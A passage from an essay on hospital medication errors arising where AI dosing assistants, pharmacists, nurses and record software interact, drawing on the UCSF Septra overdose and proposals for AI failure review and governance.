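2. The prescriber confirms that 500 mg is right for this patient and approves it.
3. The pharmacist opens an order for 500 mg. A pharmacy protocol, written before the hospital bought the assistant, tells pharmacists to halve the dose for anyone whose kidney function is half of normal or less. The pharmacist does so.
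4. The nurse gives 250 mg.

| Who adjusts for the kidneys | Dose | Average level |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 mg | 24, too high |
| The assistant or the pharmacist | 500 mg | 12, in range |
| Both | 250 mg | 6, too low |

Anyone who tested the assistant alone, or the protocol alone on a standard order, would get 500 mg and consider it correct. But an order for 500 mg looks the same whether or not somebody has already reduced it.

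The assistant then receives the low level, and its next recommendation depends on which dose it reads. If it reads the approved order, it assumes that 500 mg produced a level of only 6, so it doubles the dose to 1,000 mg. The pharmacist halves that to 500 mg, and the level comes back at a satisfactory 12. But if the patient moves to a ward where the pharmacist leaves the assistant's doses alone, the next dose is 1,000 mg and the level rises toward 24. If the assistant instead reads the 250 mg that the nurse gave, it correctly recommends 500 mg. The pharmacist again halves the dose to 250 mg, and the level stays at 6 until somebody compares the recommended dose with the dose given.

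*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests a way to find such problems early. Engineers draw the person's and the machine's steps side by side, mark each handover between them, and ask how it could fail. The paper illustrates the method with an imaginary air traffic control assistant, so it is untested in hospitals. The method has the same aim as STPA, and here it would draw attention to the step between the approved order and the pharmacy, which neither the vendor nor the pharmacy would normally test.

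Simpler cases of duplicated work do happen. A letter to residents at UT Southwestern, a medical school in Dallas, describes an intern and a resident who each asked the pharmacy to manage a patient's vancomycin. The requests went to different pharmacists, and the patient got two doses instead of one. The record system flags duplicate drug orders, but these were consultation requests, and both went through.

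### Checks left to somebody else

The opposite failure occurs when nobody makes a check because somebody else seems to have made it. AHRQ PSNet's *One Dose, Two Errors* describes a hospital where doctors needed an infectious disease specialist's approval to order amphotericin, an antifungal drug that can be toxic. A resident called the specialist, described the right patient and got approval, then entered the order in a different patient's record. The order form required only a typed statement that the specialist had approved the drug. The statement was true, but the approval was for another patient, and the specialist never saw the order.

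*EHR Issue or Unmet Standard of Care*, a case study by the malpractice insurer CRICO, describes a nurse practitioner who recorded a patient's antibiotic allergy in a pre-operative note but not in the allergy section. A resident then ordered that antibiotic, which was standard for the operation, one nurse released the order, and another gave the drug. Software that reads only the allergy section would not have warned any of them about the allergy.

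The share of earlier mistakes that later staff catch varies widely and can be very low. Vázquez‐Cornejo, Morales‐Ríos and colleagues, in *Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, studied children having chemotherapy at a Mexican hospital. Staff intercepted only 3.7% of the errors that began in prescriptions, and 94.8% of wrong-dose errors passed on through the system. If the hypothetical hospital did no better, about 19 of the month's 20 unsafe recommendations would reach patients, compared with two in the original example. These figures come from one hospital and one complicated treatment, so other hospitals may do much better, but they are a reason not to assume a dose is safe because three people have handled it.

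### The San Francisco overdose

In 2013, staff at a children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gave a 16-year-old boy about 39 times the intended dose of Septra, a common antibiotic. Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician, interviewed everyone involved for his book *The Digital Doctor* and has described the case in several interviews. The boy had a rare genetic disease and had come in for a colonoscopy. He took one Septra tablet twice a day at home, and the hospital meant to continue this.

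#### How one tablet became 38½

*Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age* (Salber, 2015) describes an overdose that began when a pharmacist asked a doctor to correct her first order so that the dose would be 160 mg, or one tablet. She typed 160, but the form was still set to milligrams per kilogram, the unit of the original order, so she ordered 160 mg for every kilogram of body weight.

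That is one tablet per kilogram, and the order came to 38½ tablets, which implies that the boy weighed about 38.5 kg. The unit made sense for the ward because, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Weighty Mistake*, prescribers have to calculate doses by weight for every patient under 40 kg.

An alert then appeared for the doctor and another for the pharmacist, and both dismissed them. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter says the pharmacist was sharing a room the size of a motor home with three colleagues while alerts came up on nearly every order. In Healthcare Informatics' *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* (2015), he says the hospital had two million alerts a month. Alert fatigue is to be expected at that rate, which is about 46 alerts a minute, day and night.

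The order went to a $7 million robot, which packed the tablets and sent them to the ward. A pharmacist used to check the robot's work, but one of the hospital's pharmacists told Wachter, in a passage quoted on Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type, that the hospital had dropped that step because the robot was so accurate. UCSF (2011) had reported 350,000 doses without an error while it was phasing in the new pharmacy. But a robot prepares a dose correctly if it packs what the order specifies, as it did with the 38½ tablets.

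The nurse, who had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar floor, had doubts about the order. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office*, she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. She scanned the first tablet, and the scanner confirmed the order and prompted her to give 38 more. The boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before his procedure, so he took them all.

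The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) recounts that the patient later became anxious and confused and felt numb all over. He then had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

| Step | What it verified | What it left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's return of the order | The first entry needed changing to 160 mg | Whether the new entry would use the right unit |
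| Order form | The number of tablets for 160 mg/kg at the boy's weight | Whether the doctor meant mg/kg |
| Alerts | The order called for a warning | Whether anyone read the warning |
| Robot | The package matched the order | Whether the order was right |
| Barcode scan | Each tablet matched the order | Whether the order was right |
| Nurse | The dose looked strange | Whether the earlier checks could have missed it |

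#### Confirmations that carried no information

The nurse reasoned that the order had already passed a doctor and a pharmacist, and that the scanner would settle any remaining doubt. Her reasoning would have been sound if the scanner had compared the dose with the boy's usual one, but at that stage, in Wachter's words, "the barcode's job is to defend the order." The scan would have given the same result whether the order was right or wrong, so the result was not evidence either way. Because it ended her doubts anyway, having the scanner was worse than having none.

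Wachter thinks a pharmacy technician pouring tablets from a jar would have stopped halfway to ask a question. That is plausible, but people also miss absurd quantities when they handle them directly. In a legal case discussed in The Hospitalist, a patient received 180,000 mg of acetylcysteine, although the plaintiff put the maximum at 14,600 mg. At least one pharmacist and two nurses let the order through, even though it emptied the pharmacy's stock and required an emergency resupply.

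The San Francisco overdose did not involve an AI model. The form multiplied two numbers, the alerts followed fixed rules, and the robot and scanner worked as designed. An AI reviewer might have helped, since 6,160 mg is far more than the 160 mg the patient took at home. The case is relevant to AI because a dose recommended by AI passes through a similar chain of steps. If a dosing assistant supplies the order and every later step compares the drug with that order, most of those steps can't detect a bad recommendation. The assistant would also give a nurse who doubted the dose one more reason to think that somebody had checked it.

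Wachter chose this single case because it was so dramatic, so it can't show how often such cases occur. He believes computers have made hospitals safer overall. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care*, he points out that paper records had their own dangers, such as illegible prescriptions.

### One weight for two departments

The VA's weight rule went wrong because two departments needed different things from the same field in the record, not because anyone duplicated a correction or skipped a check. Ward staff wanted the latest measured weight, while cancer specialists wanted a weight that stayed fixed until they changed it.

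A hypothetical example shows why neither department can simply get what it wants. Suppose a specialist prescribes a cancer drug at 5 mg per kilogram and plans a course of 350 mg doses for a 70 kg patient. Halfway through the course, a primary care clinic weighs the patient in a coat and boots and records 74 kg. The rule updates the weight field, which raises each remaining planned dose to 370 mg. The extra 20 mg may do no harm, but the specialist never chose it, and somebody has to recheck the plan to find out what changed.

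Suppose the informatics team switches the rule off. This protects the chemotherapy plans but puts ward patients at risk of doses based on outdated weights. For example, if a patient who weighed 95 kg two years ago arrives on a ward weighing 80 kg and nobody enters the new weight, an antibiotic dosed at 10 mg per kilogram comes out at 950 mg instead of 800 mg, an overdose of 19%.

Locking the weight only for chemotherapy patients causes a problem when one of them comes into hospital with an infection and needs an antibiotic dose based on today's weight. The record could hold two labelled weights, one for the treatment plan and one for everything else. The informatics team would then have to decide which weight each dosing rule should use, which is a lot of work for three or four people with 4,000 rules.

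Somebody also needs the authority to choose. Thomas and colleagues recommend giving the rules a formal owner who watches for unintended effects, and whose role survives staff turnover and reorganisations. An owner from one specialty probably wouldn't solve this problem, since an oncologist would be inclined to lock the weight and a ward physician to update it, so the owner needs to hear from both. Even that may not be enough at the VA, because the VA has to keep its rules partly in line with those of the Department of Defense, which has its own priorities.

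### Who learns of a failure

These problems get fixed only if someone who can change the form, protocol or rule hears about them. In the double-reduction case, the evening prescriber sees a level of 6 and raises the dose. The pharmacist has gone home, and the informatics team and the vendor have no reason to think anything is wrong.

Even when staff report an error, they may leave out the software's part in it. In AHRQ PSNet's *New Insights on Safety and Health IT*, Wachter mentions a study that attributed 6% of about 100,000 reported medication errors to technology. He thinks the true share is higher. If a doctor ignores an important alert after receiving 57 others that day, staff may blame the doctor in the report and not mention the earlier alerts.

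Other hospitals learned about the San Francisco overdose partly by luck. Wachter happened to be at the meeting where UCSF staff analysed it. To share the case, he then needed permission from the patient and from the hospital's risk lawyer, chief medical officer and chief executive. He told Healthcare Informatics that he doubts he would have got it if the boy had died. If other hospitals behave the same way, outsiders are least likely to hear about the worst cases.

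#### A review meeting for AI failures

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a regular review modelled on the conferences where surgeons discuss deaths and complications. A clinician who notices a problem fills in a short form covering the tool, its input and output, what a safe output would have been, and what staff did next. Investigators save the logs and the model version. A panel with clinical, technical and safety expertise then classifies the event by what set it off, how the risk arose, how it affected care and what should change. Every review ends with a corrective action, a named owner and a deadline.

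The proposal suits interaction failures because the panel doesn't have to choose between blaming the AI and blaming the clinician. For the 250 mg dose, the panel could record that two protocols covered the same kidney problem and that the order didn't show the first reduction. Mui and colleagues want the panel to be independent of the people who develop the AI or deal with its vendor, and to have explicit authority to assign repairs to clinical departments, the informatics team and the vendor. This would help the VA's health IT team, which never receives the findings when an investigation implicates one of its rules.

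There is very little evidence so far on whether the classification works. Mui and colleagues tried it on five illustrative cases, including one in which an AI recommended a daily refill of methotrexate without recognising the danger of taking it daily instead of weekly. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but both had helped to write the proposal. In each case an AI gave bad advice in answer to a single prompt. None involved good advice that failed because it conflicted with someone else's protocol, so the trial barely tests whether the method works for interaction failures.

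The review also depends on someone recognising that the AI was involved, a limitation that Mui and colleagues acknowledge. The double reduction would be easy to miss because the assistant's recommendation was correct, and the chart shows only that a pharmacist lowered the dose and the infection got worse.

#### What 107 comments showed

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback process that was already running. The agent, Hyperscribe, listens to a consultation and turns it into entries in the patient's record. It can create a prescription entry from what the clinician says, but it isn't a dosing tool. Clinicians sent 107 comments from inside the software between September and December 2025.

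One clinician reported that when a patient described her father's psychiatric problems, the agent recorded them as hers. The developers traced this to a vague instruction about identifying speakers, rewrote the instruction and changed the speech-recognition service. Complaints of this type then fell to two. They could find the fault because the software keeps a record of each stage between the audio and the chart. Before releasing any change, they tested it on 823 cases for which clinicians had written scoring criteria.

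The share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% to 30% over the period, and the share with praise rose from 14% to 45%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that the process works. But the numbers are small, and the percentages are consistent with as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. The share reporting errors would also fall if annoyed clinicians stopped commenting, even if the error rate stayed the same. Shah and colleagues reply that clinicians kept commenting, which makes this less likely, but the commenters were early adopters and several of the researchers work for the company that makes the agent.

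The comments don't explain the main improvement in test scores. The median rose from 84% to 95% over seven versions, and nearly all of the gain came when the developers switched to newer underlying models. Four earlier versions, with changes to prompts and structure, scored about the same. The comments may have helped with faults that the tests didn't cover, such as awkward controls.

Counting comments also treats them as equally important. Shah and colleagues' example of an issue that needs longer investigation is one patient's data appearing in another's record with no known cause. One such report matters more than forty complaints that notes are too brief. It might justify switching the agent off that afternoon, so somebody needs the power to do so.

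### Who may stop the system

The nurse in San Francisco could have refused to give the tablets, but according to Wachter, she didn't feel she had permission to "stop the assembly line," an allusion to factories where any worker can pull a cord to halt production. Even if a hospital tells nurses they can withhold a dose, that permission does little to help a nurse on a busy evening in an unfamiliar ward unless someone is free to answer questions about the dose.

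Holding a single dose usually causes little disruption. If nurses at a hypothetical hospital that gives 5,000 doses a day held one dose in 500, and each hold took ten minutes to resolve, the holds would take 100 minutes a day in total. The boy's tablet was a long-term medicine, so a short delay would have mattered far less than the overdose. A delay could do more harm when a patient needs a drug within minutes, so clinicians would have to agree in advance which doses a nurse can hold without asking first.

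Suspending the assistant for a whole ward or hospital is a bigger step, but a pharmacist who notices two double reductions in a week should be able to suspend its kidney adjustments that day, without waiting for a committee. Mui and colleagues list restricting an AI's use as a possible corrective action, but their panel assigns corrective actions after the review, and more patients may get 250 mg in the meantime.

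Stopping the assistant can also cause harm if other staff don't know about it. Suppose the pharmacy has agreed to leave kidney adjustments to the assistant. One night the informatics team switches it off, and a prescriber enters the standard 1,000 mg dose by hand. The pharmacist assumes the dose has already been adjusted for the patient's kidneys and releases it. The patient's drug level rises towards 24 because the prescriber and pharmacist both relied on an adjustment that nobody was making. Whoever suspends the assistant has to tell the people who depend on it, and someone has to decide when it is safe to turn it back on.

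### Coordinating the changes

The most direct remedy for a double correction is to make one party responsible for each adjustment. The hospital could decide that the assistant adjusts for kidney function, and that pharmacists may query the result but not change it themselves. This keeps the pharmacist's check and prevents the second halving. However, pharmacists may stop checking once the adjustment is no longer theirs, and the assistant's errors could then go uncorrected.

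Showing the reason for a dose makes it less likely that someone will reduce it a second time by mistake. If an order reads "500 mg, halved from 1,000 mg for kidney function", the pharmacist can see that the dose has already been reduced and check the calculation. This adds a few words to a screen that a prescriber may look at for 45 seconds, but they are useful. The hospital could also rewrite its protocols to specify a final dose instead of a change, so that if two people each apply the protocol, the patient still gets 500 mg rather than 250 mg.

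Handovers need the same care. When the pharmacist in San Francisco returned the order, the doctor's correction could have come back alongside the original, so that a jump to 38½ tablets stood out. Wachter writes that a worried nurse used to tap the doctor on the shoulder, but now the doctor may be two floors away at a computer. A message attached to the order can replace some of that conversation if the recipient has to answer it before the dose goes out. Requiring an answer for every order would overburden staff, so it makes sense to require one only for large changes and for orders that somebody has already sent back.

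These remedies follow fairly directly from the cases, but nobody in them tested whether they reduce harm. They would also have done little for the VA's weight rule, because the two departments would still want different numbers even if everyone knew exactly who set the weight and why.

### Whether anyone is accountable

If a wrong dose passes through a doctor, a pharmacist, a nurse and several programs, each person can blame the others. Critics of explaining accidents by the whole system worry that nobody will be held accountable. Wachter, who partly shares this worry, told Lean Blog about hospitals where staff cleaned their hands only half as often as they should. Managers called this a system problem, although there was a gel dispenser every three feet. Wachter thought people were ignoring a reasonable rule.

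A court can divide liability among clinicians who share responsibility for a patient's treatment. *Physician and Pharmacist Liability* describes a cardiologist who prescribed 1,200 mg of the heart drug amiodarone three times a day, when 400 mg is typical, and a pharmacist who didn't notice. The patient had a stroke after the first dose and died 18 months later. A jury awarded $1 million, $750,000 from the cardiologist and $250,000 from the pharmacist. New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner likewise found a paediatric registrar, two pharmacists and a pharmacy each in breach in one case. MDedge warns clinicians that jurors will hold them individually responsible even when they only continue a colleague's order.

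The fear that nobody will be accountable is therefore exaggerated, at least where somebody made a recognisable mistake. Accountability is harder to assign for the double reduction, because the prescriber and the pharmacist both followed the hospital's rules. Disciplining either of them would leave the next patient with the same 250 mg. The people who never handled the order but introduced the assistant without revising the pharmacy's protocol were best placed to prevent the double reduction.

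Mui and colleagues want reviews to be "blame-free but not accountability-free". In practice, the hospital doesn't punish the pharmacist for following the protocol, but it does hold a named person to a deadline for changing it. UCSF fired nobody after the overdose, and the doctor, pharmacist and nurse all spoke openly to Wachter. The UT Southwestern letter began with a complaint that accused the residents over the two vancomycin doses. Its writer investigated and found out how the duplicate requests had got through, and argues that blame would have discouraged people from reporting such events.

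That approach still has to account for the clinician who ignores a sensible rule, though it isn't always clear how much of the fault is the clinician's. A doctor who dismisses a warning about 38½ tablets has made a serious mistake, but the hospital that sent out two million alerts a month had trained its doctors to dismiss them. It helps to decide who is responsible for each adjustment before the software goes into use, so that if a patient gets 250 mg, the person responsible can't say they thought the pharmacy was handling it.
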